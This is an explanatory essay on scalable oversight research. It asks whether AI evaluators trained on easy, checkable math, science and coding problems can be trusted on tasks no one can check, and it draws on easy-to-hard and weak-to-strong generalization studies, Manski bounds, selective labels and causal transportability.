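# Do hard but checkable problems represent the tasks no one can check?

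## What a difficulty split is and what it stands in for

To make a held-out difficulty split, researchers divide one dataset into easy items, which they use to train an AI system, and harder items with known answers, which they keep back for testing. Researchers who study AI oversight often use these splits to imitate a situation they cannot set up directly, in which a system does work that nobody can grade.

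Developers train language models on example answers that people write, or have people rate a model's answers and train it to make highly rated behaviour more likely. (The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Both methods depend on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human could reliably say whether that code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Human labels become unreliable well before tasks get that hard. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people with a doctorate or studying for one can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems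 wrong, although the problems have objective answers. The general problem of giving a model good feedback when its outputs are hard to assess is called scalable oversight.

Testing a training method for tasks no one can check would require comparing the system's outputs with the ground truth, meaning the correct label or verdict for each item. But the reason to invent such a method is that no one has those verdicts. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that nobody will have ground truth for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate. They allow themselves to use it in today's experiments for scientific purposes only.

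The difficulty split is a way around this problem. Researchers take a dataset in which every item has a known answer and sort the items by difficulty. They train a system on the easy items with their answers, and treat the hard items as if nobody knew the answers. After training, they use the hidden answers to measure how often the system was right on the hard items.

A task is checkable if an answer key, a program, a proof checker or a group of experts can reliably settle whether an output is correct. It is uncheckable if no available person or procedure can reliably tell a good output from a bad one. An uncheckable task is superhuman if it can't be checked because it exceeds human ability. Every item in a difficulty split is checkable, including the hardest, because an item without a known answer could not count toward the score.

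### The MATH dataset

MATH is the dataset that comes up most often in this work. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) assembled it from American high-school mathematics competitions and described it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It has 12,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, in seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus. Each problem comes with a written solution and a short final answer.

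Each problem also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, which the dataset takes from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. Within each subject, the problems that are easiest for humans get a 1 and the hardest get a 5. As a rough guide, the first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, while questions from the AIME, an invitational exam for high scorers, are level 5. Because the levels are relative to the subject, a level 5 problem in one subject can look more elementary than a level 1 problem in another. For example, computing 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100 is level 1 intermediate algebra, while finding how many values one can get by inserting parentheses into 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 + 1 is level 5 prealgebra.

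Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, has a copy of part of the test set that illustrates the tiers. In one level 2 problem, six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches, form a regular hexagon, and the solver must find the hexagon's perimeter. Each side of a triangle is 7 inches and the hexagon has six such sides, so its perimeter is 42 inches.

One level 5 problem concerns a polynomial p of degree 5 whose value at n is n/(n² − 1) for each whole number n from 2 to 7. The task is to find p(8). The answer is 3/56, not the 8/63 that the formula gives, because p only has to match the formula at those six points. The solution uses a new polynomial, (x² − 1)p(x) − x, which equals zero at all six points. Those zeros determine the new polynomial except for two constants, which can be found by substituting 1 and −1 for x.

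The second problem takes far more skill to solve than the first but no more effort to grade. Models write their final answer inside a marked box, and a program compares it with the stored answer. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote rules so that harmless differences do not count as errors. For example, the program ignores spaces and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number.

They also gave 20 random test problems to six university students, who had an hour and had to calculate by hand. A student who does not like mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18, and missed the other two only because of arithmetic errors. Language models of the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on the dataset. Two years later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), also from OpenAI, reported a system that solved 78.2% of a representative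 500-problem subset of the test set, which later work calls MATH500. So MATH was very hard for the models of 2021, but it was never hard for people to check.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) splits these levels into easy tasks (levels 1 to 3) and hard tasks (levels 4 and 5). The training data include the problems, worked solutions and answers for the easy tasks, but only the questions for the hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues estimate that the problems are spread over the five levels in a ratio of about 1:2:2:3:3, so a little under half are easy. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* is a separate benchmark made of the 1,324 level 5 problems in the original test set.

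Sun and colleagues say the arrangement simulates a world with many solved problems and some major unresolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. On the hard side, a competition exercise like the polynomial above therefore stands in for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

### Generators and evaluators

Most of these experiments involve two models, a generator that produces candidate solutions and an evaluator that gives each candidate a score. When developers use those scores to train a generator, they call the evaluator a reward model.

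The two main kinds of evaluator learn from different labels. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. Its labels are easy to produce because a program can check the final answer. A process reward model learns to predict whether each step of a solution is correct, so a reviewer, usually a person, has to read the steps to label them.

In an example from Lightman and colleagues, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. The generator's solution calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5, and arrives at 5x = 6x − 14, which gives 14. A human labeller reads the solution and marks each line as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral is for ambiguous steps, such as one that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. If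 the generator had written 5x = 6x − 7, the labeller would have marked that line as the error, whereas the label for an outcome reward model would have shown only that the final answer was wrong. Lightman's team collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems and released them as the PRM800K dataset, which Sun and colleagues then used for their own split.

Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying its step scores, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. A ten-step solution whose steps each score 0.95 gets about 0.60. An evaluator is usually tested with a selection task, in which the generator writes many solutions to the same problem, the evaluator ranks them, and a program checks the final answer of the top one. A better evaluator ranks a correct solution first more often.

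A solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and checking only the final answer won't catch this. An outcome reward model learns to treat such a solution as correct because its label is positive. The solution also counts as a success when researchers use the answer key to score either kind of evaluator.

Sun and colleagues rely on the evaluator because judging a solution is often easier than producing one. An evaluator trained on labels for levels 1 to 3 might therefore still rank solutions sensibly on levels 4 and 5, where the generator needs help. They report that it does.

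### Right labels on easy items, or flawed labels from a weaker model

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a model performs on hard items when it has been given labels for easy items only. The labels are reliable, and training and testing differ in the difficulty of the items. A typical experiment compares three versions of one model on the same hard questions. Hase and colleagues, for example, tested on college-level science questions and gave one version labelled high-school questions, a second labelled college questions, and a third no labelled examples. The gap between the second and third versions' scores shows how much labels on hard items improve performance, and the first version's score shows how much of that improvement easy labels can provide. In their experiments, easy labels provided most of it. The design represents a future in which people can judge some tasks well, and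 for the rest give no labels and hope that what the model has learned carries over.

Weak-to-strong generalization starts from a different picture, in which people do label the hard tasks and make mistakes. Burns and colleagues put a small model in the place of the human. They first train the small model on true labels, and then have it label new examples, which it does with errors. Next they train a much larger model on those flawed labels. Finally they train another copy of the large model on the true labels, to see what it can do with perfect supervision. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is the large model's gain over its weak teacher, divided by the gain that true labels would have brought:

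performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

In one of the smaller experiments by Burns and colleagues, on recognising pictures, the weak teacher had an accuracy of 56.6%. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on the teacher's labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones. The teacher's labels therefore gave it 7.6 of the 18.3 points it could have gained over the teacher, or 41.5%. Burns and colleagues say the analogy may be too optimistic because future models may copy human mistakes more readily than today's strong models copy those of weak ones, and because today's models were probably trained on human-written text that contains much of the relevant knowledge.

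An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) explains that the easy-to-hard design is a case of covariate shift, in which the questions change between training and testing but the rule that connects a question to its correct answer stays the same. The weak-to-strong design has more to do with noisy labels, which misstate that rule. The appendix leaves open which design is closer to the problem people will face with superhuman systems. But both need true labels for the final scoring, so both raise the question of what a checkable test can reveal about uncheckable work.

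### Three kinds of validity

Social scientists faced a similar question long before AI researchers did. Someone who tries out a teaching method in two schools wants to know whether it works in schools in general. In a 1963 handbook on experimental design in educational research, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley distinguished two kinds of validity. A study has internal validity if the treatment caused the difference that the researchers observed, and external validity if the result also holds for people, places and conditions outside the study. In a 2002 successor volume, William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Campbell treat construct validity as a further kind, which concerns whether a test measures what it is named for.

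A difficulty split is internally valid if the labels on easy items caused the good performance on hard ones. For a fair comparison, Hase and colleagues gave the easy-trained and hard-trained versions equal numbers of examples. They could not rule out that the open models they used had already seen the test questions, so some of the correct answers may have come from memory. Lightman and colleagues removed most of that doubt in one test by using school and competition exams that came out after they had compiled their training data.

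Construct validity is whether a score measures what it is taken to measure. Sun and colleagues say they judge their evaluators mainly by the accuracy of the answers selected through ranking, not by how well the evaluators verify individual steps. That measure is sensible for someone who wants correct answers, but it is a weaker test of whether an evaluator can recognise sound reasoning, because some solutions reach the right answer by luck.

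A study can do well on both counts and still leave external validity open. Researchers ordinarily test external validity by repeating the study on new cases, such as by trying the teaching method at a third school. They can't do this with uncheckable tasks, because nobody could score the results. Hase and colleagues list as limitations that they could only use datasets that humans had reliably labelled, and that their results may not carry over to questions, such as unsolved scientific ones, for which almost no amount of human effort yields accurate labels. *CrowdMath* (2026), a dataset of discussions in which mathematicians work together on open problems, similarly cautions that competition-style benchmarks suit problems with known solutions and are less representative of complex open ones.

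The polynomial exercise and the Riemann hypothesis may have something in common, but it isn't obvious that they have enough. What would have to be true of the hidden hard tier, and of the tasks that have no labels, for a score on the first to be evidence about the second?

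## What experiments on difficulty splits have found

A score on a hidden hard tier can support a claim about uncheckable tasks only if models trained on easy items do well on that tier. Two studies from 2024 measured how well they do. Sun and colleagues trained evaluators on easy programming and competition mathematics problems, while Hase and colleagues trained models to answer school and college questions directly. Both used open models that are weak by current standards, so the differences between training conditions matter more than the absolute scores.

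### Training on levels 1 to 3

Sun and colleagues started from Llemma, an open language model for mathematics that comes in versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (7b and 34b). Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them is usually more capable. The researchers set aside 500 problems from MATH, known as MATH500, for the final test and another 500 for validation, which they used to decide when to stop training. That left 11,500 for training.

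The solutions that come with MATH skip many steps, which makes them hard for a model to imitate, so the team took solutions from two other datasets. In each dataset, a single AI model had written the solutions for every difficulty level. A base version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, and people labelled the steps. ChatGPT wrote the solutions in MetaMath, and the step labels came from Math-Shepherd, an automatic method. It has a model continue a solution many times from a given step, and the step gets a better label the more often the model reaches the right answer.

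The team first tested generators alone, training them by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. A 7b generator trained only on solutions to easy PRM800K problems got 19.8% of MATH500 right, compared with 20.6% for one trained on all five levels. The widest gap was for the 34b generator trained on MetaMath, at 32.2% against 35.4%. On level 4 and 5 problems alone, the 7b generators trained on easy problems did slightly better than those trained on all levels, with 12.2% against 9.9% for PRM800K and 14.9% against 13.7% for MetaMath.

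Labels on hard problems therefore improved these generators little, so there was hardly any gap for easy labels to close. Sun and colleagues give a related reason for not computing a measure like the performance gap recovered: models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on everything.

They then trained three kinds of evaluator on the easy levels. Two were the outcome reward model and the process reward model described earlier. The third, which they call an outcome and process reward model, learns from both sets of labels and scores each step, then the whole solution at the end.

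### Choosing among many solutions

One way to use an evaluator is to select among many solutions, as described earlier. Without an evaluator, the usual method is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. Weighted voting adds up the evaluator's scores for the solutions that reach each answer and takes the answer with the highest total. Best-of-n takes the single solution with the highest score.

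Sun and colleagues illustrate weighted voting with a level 5 problem about finding the length in metres of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel 1 kilometre. The robot moves at 400 metres an hour, so the answer is 10. In 139 sampled solutions, the generator mixed up the units, divided 90 by 2.5 and got 36. Only 99 solutions reached 10, so majority voting gives 36. Weighted voting gives 10, because the evaluator's scores add up to 23.7 for the 99 right solutions and 11.3 for the 139 wrong ones.

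The 34b generator and the combined 34b evaluator reached 52.5% on MATH500 with 1,024 solutions per problem, compared with 46.5% for majority voting with the same generator. The team also paired large generators with small evaluators, and small generators with large evaluators. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on each tier, first with majority voting and then with weighted voting.

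| Generator | Evaluator | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7b | 7b | 56.8 → 63.2 | 19.2 → 24.1 |
| 7b | 34b | 56.8 → 66.5 | 19.2 → 27.8 |
| 34b | 7b | 68.5 → 72.7 | 26.4 → 30.7 |
| 34b | 34b | 68.5 → 74.4 | 26.4 → 32.6 |

An evaluator trained with no labels above level 3 improved the choice of answers on levels 4 and 5 in every pairing. With the two 34b models, the gain on those levels was 6.2 percentage points, or about 16 problems. This is the paper's best evidence that an evaluator's training on easy problems carries over to harder ones.

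Sun and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do, because, they say, weighted voting had a more pronounced advantage on harder problems. Whether it did depends on how one measures the advantage. The gains in percentage points were similar on the easy and hard levels, and a little larger on the easy levels with a 7b generator. The gains on the hard levels were much larger as a share of the starting score (23% against 9% on the easy levels, for the two 34b models), but smaller as a share of the problems that majority voting got wrong (8% against 19%).

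To test the claim more directly, one could train a second evaluator on labels from all five levels, measure how much better it ranks solutions to hard problems than the easy-trained evaluator does, and compare that difference with the corresponding difference between generators. The re-ranking results instead compare the easy-trained evaluator with majority voting. They show that the evaluator was useful on hard problems, but not how much better it would have done if it had also been trained on labels for them.

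Much of the benefit also came from combining scores with votes. Best-of-n uses only the solution that the evaluator scores highest. With 1,024 solutions from the 34b generator, best-of-n with the 34b evaluator reached 27.0% accuracy on the hard levels, against 26.4% for majority voting, and did slightly worse than majority voting on the easy levels. The team suspects over-optimization, meaning that a search through enough solutions turns up some that score well because of the evaluator's mistakes. Best-of-n had a larger advantage over majority voting when the evaluator was much larger than the generator. With a 7b generator and a 34b evaluator, it reached 26.0% on the hard levels, against 19.2% for majority voting.

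A separate test measured how accurately the evaluators judged single solutions. It used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to MATH500 problems, so guessing would score 50%. The combined 7b evaluator classified 74.4% of them correctly, the outcome model 71.7% and the process model 63.5%. On individual steps from PRM800K, the process model did best at 80.4%, followed by the combined evaluator at 79.8% and the outcome model at 64.3%. An evaluator can therefore improve the selection of answers while misjudging about a quarter of solutions, because errors on single solutions partly cancel in a vote over a thousand of them.

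The 34b outcome model was trained without step labels, yet with weighted voting it raised accuracy on the hard levels to 30.2%, compared with 29.4% for the process model. Sun and colleagues found that the outcome model's verdicts agreed more closely with the process model's than with the answer key. They think it is easier for the model to learn what correct steps look like than to work out the final answer and compare. If so, the skill that carries over to hard problems is recognising sound steps, since many steps in a level 5 solution are of a kind that also occurs at level 3.

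The gains were much smaller on MetaMath, where the generator was better and the step labels were automatic. Weighted voting there raised the 7b generator's accuracy on the hard levels from 22.3% to 23.4%, a gain of about three problems. No ranking method can succeed on a problem unless the generator solves it at least once. At level 1 the generators found a correct solution to nearly every problem with enough attempts, but at level 5 many problems had no correct solution among the samples. The re-ranking results on hard problems therefore apply only to problems the generator sometimes solved.

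### Training the generator with the evaluator's scores

An evaluator can also supply rewards in reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues trained the 7b model this way and tested it with one solution per problem. On easy problems, the reward came from the answer key, in some runs together with a process reward model. On hard problems, it came from the process reward model alone, which had learned only from easy problems.

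The other headline result is the best run's score of 34.0% on MATH500. That is five problems out of 500 more than the previous best reinforcement learning result, 33.0%, which came from a model trained on all difficulty levels.

Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from easy problems. MATH500 has 238 problems on levels 1 to 3 and 262 on levels 4 and 5, so the percentages for these runs convert to whole numbers of problems, which the table shows for the most relevant runs. PPO (proximal policy optimization) scores fresh solutions throughout training. In each round of iterative DPO (direct preference optimization), the generator writes eight solutions to each question and then learns to prefer the better ones.

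| Run (7b generator) | Easy, of 238 | Hard, of 262 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PRM800K** | | | |
| Before reinforcement learning | 67 | 32 | 19.8% |
| PPO, easy questions, answer key | 100 | 37 | 27.4% |
| PPO, all questions, easy answer key and evaluator | 108 | 39 | 29.4% |
| PPO, all questions, full answer key | 100 | 28 | 25.6% |
| **MetaMath** | | | |
| Before reinforcement learning | 105 | 39 | 28.8% |
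| PPO, easy questions, answer key | 121 | 40 | 32.2% |
| PPO, all questions, easy answer key and evaluator | 128 | 42 | 34.0% |
| PPO, all questions, full answer key | 121 | 35 | 31.2% |
| DPO, easy questions, answer key and evaluator | 128 | 42 | 34.0% |
| DPO, all questions, easy answer key and evaluator | 118 | 28 | 29.2% |

In the best PRM800K run, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easy levels and from 12.2% to 14.9% on the hard ones. Overall accuracy rose by 9.6 points, or 48 problems, of which 41 were easy and seven were hard. The hard levels therefore contributed 1.4 of the 9.6 points.

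The gain of seven problems could be due to chance. Treating the 262 hard problems as a random sample of such problems gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2 percentage points and their difference a standard error of about 3. The gain on the hard levels was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 8.5. The gain on the easy levels was 17.2 points, with a standard error of about 4.4, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

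This calculation ignores that both models answered the same problems, and a problem-by-problem comparison could be more precise. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if the trained model kept all 32 correct answers and added seven, but a plausible one if it gained 20 and lost 13. The totals fit either case. The same caution applies to the re-ranking results, where the 16 additional hard problems amount to 6.2 points, with a margin of nearly 8 by the simple method. But re-ranking produced gains in all four pairings of models, and the largest gain, 8.6 points, exceeds its margin.

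The evaluator accounted for only part of the gain of seven hard problems in the PRM800K run. A generator trained only on easy questions, with rewards based on the answer key and no evaluator, solved 37 hard problems. Adding hard questions and the evaluator raised the number to 39. On MetaMath, the numbers were 40 and 42. Most of the small gain on PRM800K therefore came from practice on easy questions, which didn't require an evaluator to judge hard solutions.

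On MetaMath, the DPO run that used only easy questions matched the headline score of 34.0%. When the team added hard questions, with the evaluator as the only source of reward for them, the number of hard problems solved fell to 28, from 39 before reinforcement learning. This fall doesn't show in the overall score, which rose slightly from 28.8% to 29.2% because the model solved 13 more easy problems. The fall is within sampling error by the simple method, but this was the only DPO run in the table that trained on hard problems without an answer key for them.

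Sun and colleagues emphasise a different comparison. Their PPO runs with labels on easy problems only beat runs with an answer key for all five difficulty levels, by 29.4% to 25.6% on PRM800K and by 34.0% to 31.2% on MetaMath. The models trained with the full key even solved fewer hard problems than before reinforcement learning. This is probably because a weak generator almost never reaches the right answer to a hard problem, so it learns little from the key, whereas a process reward model can reward a good partial attempt. This is an advantage of step-by-step rewards, but it also means that the fully labelled runs were easy to beat.

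Answers to hard problems may also have slightly influenced the easy-only runs. The team chose which version of each model to keep by its accuracy on a validation set that covers all five levels. Someone with a tier of problems that no one can check could not choose in the same way.

### Programming problems

To see whether the result extends beyond mathematics, Sun and colleagues repeated the re-ranking experiment on APPS, a dataset of programming problems in three difficulty tiers. They tested on 100 introductory, 300 interview and 100 competition problems. The generators were two sizes of Code Llama, an open model for programming. The evaluator, an outcome reward model trained only on introductory problems, picked one program out of 16. Under the strict measure, a program is correct if it passes all the problem's tests.

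With the 34b model, the strict score was 8.0% when the generator wrote a single program, always choosing the most likely next word, and 13.0% when the evaluator picked from 16 programs. The number of problems solved rose from 21 to 30 on the introductory tier, from 18 to 32 on the interview tier and from 1 to 3 on the competition tier. With the 7b model, the number of competition problems solved rose from 0 to 3.

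The interview results support transfer by one step in difficulty. The competition results are too few to support much, partly because the generator rarely produced a correct program for those problems. For the 34b model, at least one of the 16 programs was correct for 44 introductory problems, 55 interview problems and 8 competition problems, so a perfect evaluator could have succeeded only on these. The actual evaluator found a correct program for about two-thirds of these introductory problems, a little under 60% of the interview problems and 3 of the 8 competition problems. This decline would be expected if judging became less reliable with distance from the training problems, but a correct program is also easier to find when more of the 16 are correct.

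### How much of the benefit of hard labels easy labels provide

Hase and colleagues worked without a separate evaluator. They summed up their comparison of easy labels, hard labels and no labels in one number, the supervision gap recovered:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on the same hard test questions, and "unsupervised" refers to the model that had no labelled examples. Suppose a model gets 50% of college questions right without labelled examples, 60% after training on college questions and 58% after training on high-school questions. The hard labels added 10 points and the easy labels added 8, so the supervision gap recovered is 8/10, or 80%.

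The formula resembles the "performance gap recovered" measure from the weak-to-strong experiments, but its baseline is the strong model's accuracy without any training instead of the weak teacher's accuracy. Hase and colleagues chose this baseline because a strong model with no labels can already be much better than a weaker model with them. When that happens, comparing with the weaker model would make the labels look more useful than they are.

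This kind of ratio becomes unstable when training on hard labels improves the score only slightly. If training on college questions had raised the score in the example only from 50% to 52%, an error of one point in the easy-trained score would shift the result by 50 percentage points. The ratio also doesn't measure how many questions the model gets right, so a model could recover the whole gap and still answer most of the hard test incorrectly.

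The experiments covered four datasets:

- ARC has 4,521 multiple-choice science questions from American schools, where easy meant grades 3 to 5 and hard meant grade 8.
- A selection from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, has 1,143 high-school and 603 college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science.
- StrategyQA has 2,290 yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts. Questions that need one or two facts counted as easy and those that need four or five as hard.
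- GSM8k has 8,792 grade-school word problems, with two or three reasoning steps for the easy ones and six to eleven for the hard ones.

These definitions are among the seven measures of difficulty the team used, which include expert ratings, question length and a measure based on how hard the question is for other models. The team also trained the models in three ways. The lightest was to put eight or ten worked examples before the question, without changing the model. Another was a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input and scores each answer option, much as an evaluator would. The third was a low-compute form of fine-tuning on 160 examples.

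When given examples before the question, Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, recovered between 70% and 100% of the supervision gap on all the human measures of difficulty. On ARC and MMLU, easy examples worked as well as hard ones. Fine-tuning gave similar results except on GSM8k, where the model trained on easy problems did worse on hard problems than the model trained on hard ones, but matched it on a test that mixed all difficulties. On MMLU, recovery was near 100% for Llama-2 models from 7b to 70b, so the result did not depend on using the largest model.

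Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones when people mislabel the hard ones more often. Hase and colleagues simulated this on MMLU by corrupting the labels on college questions at twice the rate of those on high-school questions. Once 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong, a linear probe trained on high-school questions did better on the college test than one trained on college questions. A team that can collect either kind of label may therefore do better with easy labels that are usually right than with hard labels that are often wrong.

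The benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew. In a further test on college questions, the team replaced the high-school examples with grade-school science questions. When the examples were placed before the question, 8th-grade examples gave 74% of the improvement that college examples gave, and 3rd-grade examples gave 57%. Hase and colleagues caution that performance may begin to decline once the gap is large enough. Third grade to college was the largest gap they tested, so we can't tell from their results where the decline would end.

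Ten grade-school questions cannot teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out what the model had already learned from its original training text, and they say they do not claim to have taught it entirely new skills. They also tested whether the examples merely show the model what an answer should look like, by trying trivially simple questions in the same format. Performance still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format was not the whole explanation.

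On this account, high recovery within these four datasets means that easy examples are nearly as good as hard ones at getting a model to use knowledge it already has. The account also explains why the easy-trained model can do so well on questions far above the level of its examples. How well it can do depends on its original training text, which covers college science well.

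## The inference from checkable problems to uncheckable tasks

Anyone who wants to use results on difficulty splits to predict how an evaluator will do on tasks no one can check needs a further argument, which can take this form:

1. An evaluator trained on easy items works on the hidden hard tier.
2. The hard tier resembles the uncheckable tasks in every respect that affects the evaluator.
3. Therefore, the evaluator works on the uncheckable tasks too.

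Better experiments can support the first premise more strongly, but a larger test set or newer exam questions would not make the hard tier more like an uncheckable task. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the premise that the hard tier resembles uncheckable tasks, and a score on the hard tier is no evidence for that premise.

The two sets of tasks need to be alike only in ways that affect the evaluator's accuracy. Research proposals are longer than competition problems, for example, but this matters only if length affects accuracy. A single difference that does affect accuracy can make the premise false. If an evaluator spots bad solutions mainly by their algebra mistakes, it will do badly on research arguments that go wrong in other ways, even if the subject and difficulty are the same.

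### What the known answers leave open

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 pieces of work and an evaluator judges whether each one is correct. Experts can check 600 of them, and they find that the evaluator judged 540 of the 600 correctly, or 90%. Nobody can check the other 400. The evaluator's overall accuracy is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = (share checkable × accuracy there) + (share uncheckable × accuracy there)

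With these numbers, the evaluator's overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × u, where u is its unknown accuracy on the uncheckable work. The overall accuracy could be anywhere from 54%, if the evaluator misjudged all 400 of those pieces, to 94%, if it judged them all correctly.

Economists call such limits Manski bounds. Manski (2003) derives them in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* for any data with missing outcomes. The range in the example is 40 points wide because 40% of the work is uncheckable. Scoring thousands more checkable tasks would make the 90% figure more precise, but the range would still be 40 points wide. For the uncheckable work alone, the range runs from 0% to 100%, so the 90% score by itself gives no information about it.

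An accuracy near 0% can't be ruled out, because an evaluator can do worse than guessing if it consistently prefers a persuasive kind of wrong answer. Guessing between "correct" and "incorrect" would be right about half the time. If we assume that the evaluator does at least that well on uncheckable work, the overall range narrows to between 74% and 94%. If we also assume that it does no better on uncheckable work than on checkable work, the range narrows to between 74% and 90%. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

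### The assumption that would close the gap

One assumption would replace the range with a single number. It is that, given a set of measured features Z, the evaluator's correctness is independent of whether the task is checkable:

P(evaluator correct | Z, checkable) = P(evaluator correct | Z, uncheckable)

In other words, among tasks with the same measured features, the evaluator is right equally often whether or not anyone can check the task. Statisticians call outcomes that meet this kind of condition "missing at random".

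Suppose Z is a difficulty rating that is either easy or hard. Of the 600 checkable tasks in the example, 400 are easy and 200 are hard. The evaluator is right on 380 of the easy ones (95%) and 160 of the hard ones (80%). Of the 400 uncheckable tasks, 40 are easy and 360 are hard. If the assumption holds, the evaluator is right on about 38 of those easy tasks and 288 of the hard ones, so its accuracy across all 1,000 tasks is 86.6%.

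Suppose the assumption is false, and the evaluator is right on only half of the hard uncheckable tasks. Its overall accuracy is then 75.8%. The observable data, including the difficulty ratings and the results on the checkable tasks, are the same in both cases. Manski calls the missing-at-random assumption "non-refutable" because no data of this kind could contradict it.

The calculation also needs checkable tasks at every value of Z that occurs among the uncheckable ones. If the uncheckable tasks are harder than anything people can check, as superhuman tasks may well be, there is no measured accuracy to carry over. A researcher would then also have to assume how accuracy changes beyond the hardest checkable tasks.

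Most difficulty splits use difficulty alone as Z. Hase and colleagues tried seven measures, but all of them were measures of difficulty. Two tasks with the same difficulty rating can differ in the style of their solutions, the form of the answer or the novelty of the methods they need, and any of these might affect an evaluator.

Adding such features to Z would make the assumption more plausible but matching tasks harder to find. Five features with three values each have 243 combinations, so the 600 checkable tasks in the example would average only about 2.5 per combination.

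### Labels that are missing for a reason

The assumption is especially doubtful when the reason an outcome is missing also affects the outcome. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes a company he advised as a graduate student, which wanted to use machine learning to make decisions about small loans. The company's records showed repayment outcomes only for applicants whom loan officers had approved. If a model recommended a loan that an officer had refused, nobody could tell whether the applicant would have repaid it.

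Suppose a model would approve 50 applicants, of whom the officers approved 40 and refused 10. If 4 of the 40 defaulted, the default rate among the model's choices could be anywhere from 8% to 28%, depending on how many of the other 10 would have defaulted. Estimating those missing outcomes from approved applicants with similar incomes could make the model look safer than it is, because the officers may have refused the 10 for something they noticed but did not record.

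The reason experts can't check a task can likewise make it hard for an evaluator. For example, experts may be unable to agree on a research conclusion because the usual signs of good work conflict, and an evaluator that learned from those signs would struggle too. The reason could also be unrelated to what the evaluator finds hard, such as when experts can't check a program only because it is too long for them to read.

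A lender can approve some applicants whom it would normally refuse and wait to see whether they repay. It can also compare two groups of officers, one stricter than the other. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that data from two such groups can narrow the range more than a comparison with either group alone. AI researchers can similarly combine ways of checking, such as a program that verifies proofs and a panel of experts. This reduces the share of uncheckable tasks, but it gives no outcomes for the tasks that neither method can settle.

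### Carrying a result to a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, give a method for deciding when a result carries over from one population to another. They call a causal effect transportable when researchers can validly apply what they learned from experiments in one population to another where they can only observe. A researcher draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and marks every place where the two populations may differ. The researcher then uses formal rules to determine whether the result carries over and which data from each population to combine.

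*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) gives an example in which two populations differ only in age. If a treatment's effect at any given age is the same in both, a researcher can adjust the overall result from the first population for the second's mix of ages, much as the calculation above adjusted for the mix of easy and hard tasks.

In another example, people's ages are the same in both populations, but a measured sign of age, such as grey hair, is related to age differently in each. If people in one town go grey earlier, a researcher who adjusted for grey hair would correct for an age difference that does not exist and get the wrong answer.

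A difficulty rating could mislead in the same way. The levels in MATH reflect how hard people find a problem, but an evaluator's accuracy may depend on something else, such as the number of steps it has to verify. If research problems and competition problems with the same rating differ in their number of steps, the evaluator's accuracy could differ between them too.

This method depends on its starting assumptions. Leaving a place in the diagram unmarked means assuming that the populations do not differ there. For an evaluator, the most important place is the link between the features it responds to and whether a solution is correct, and nobody can observe that link directly in uncheckable tasks.

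### The extrapolator's circle

The philosophers LaFollette and Shanks (1995) discuss the same difficulty with animal experiments in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*. An animal shares some properties with humans. Researchers find that it has a further property, such as developing cancer after exposure to a chemical, and infer that humans probably have it too. LaFollette and Shanks argue that this inference is sound only if the shared properties are causally connected to the further one and there are no causally relevant differences between the animal and humans.

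The requirement that there be no relevant differences is the resemblance premise applied to animal research. According to LaFollette and Shanks, researchers can be confident that this requirement is met only after they have tested humans, yet they use animals largely to avoid such tests. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. To show that a model resembles its target, researchers seem to need the knowledge of the target that they lack.

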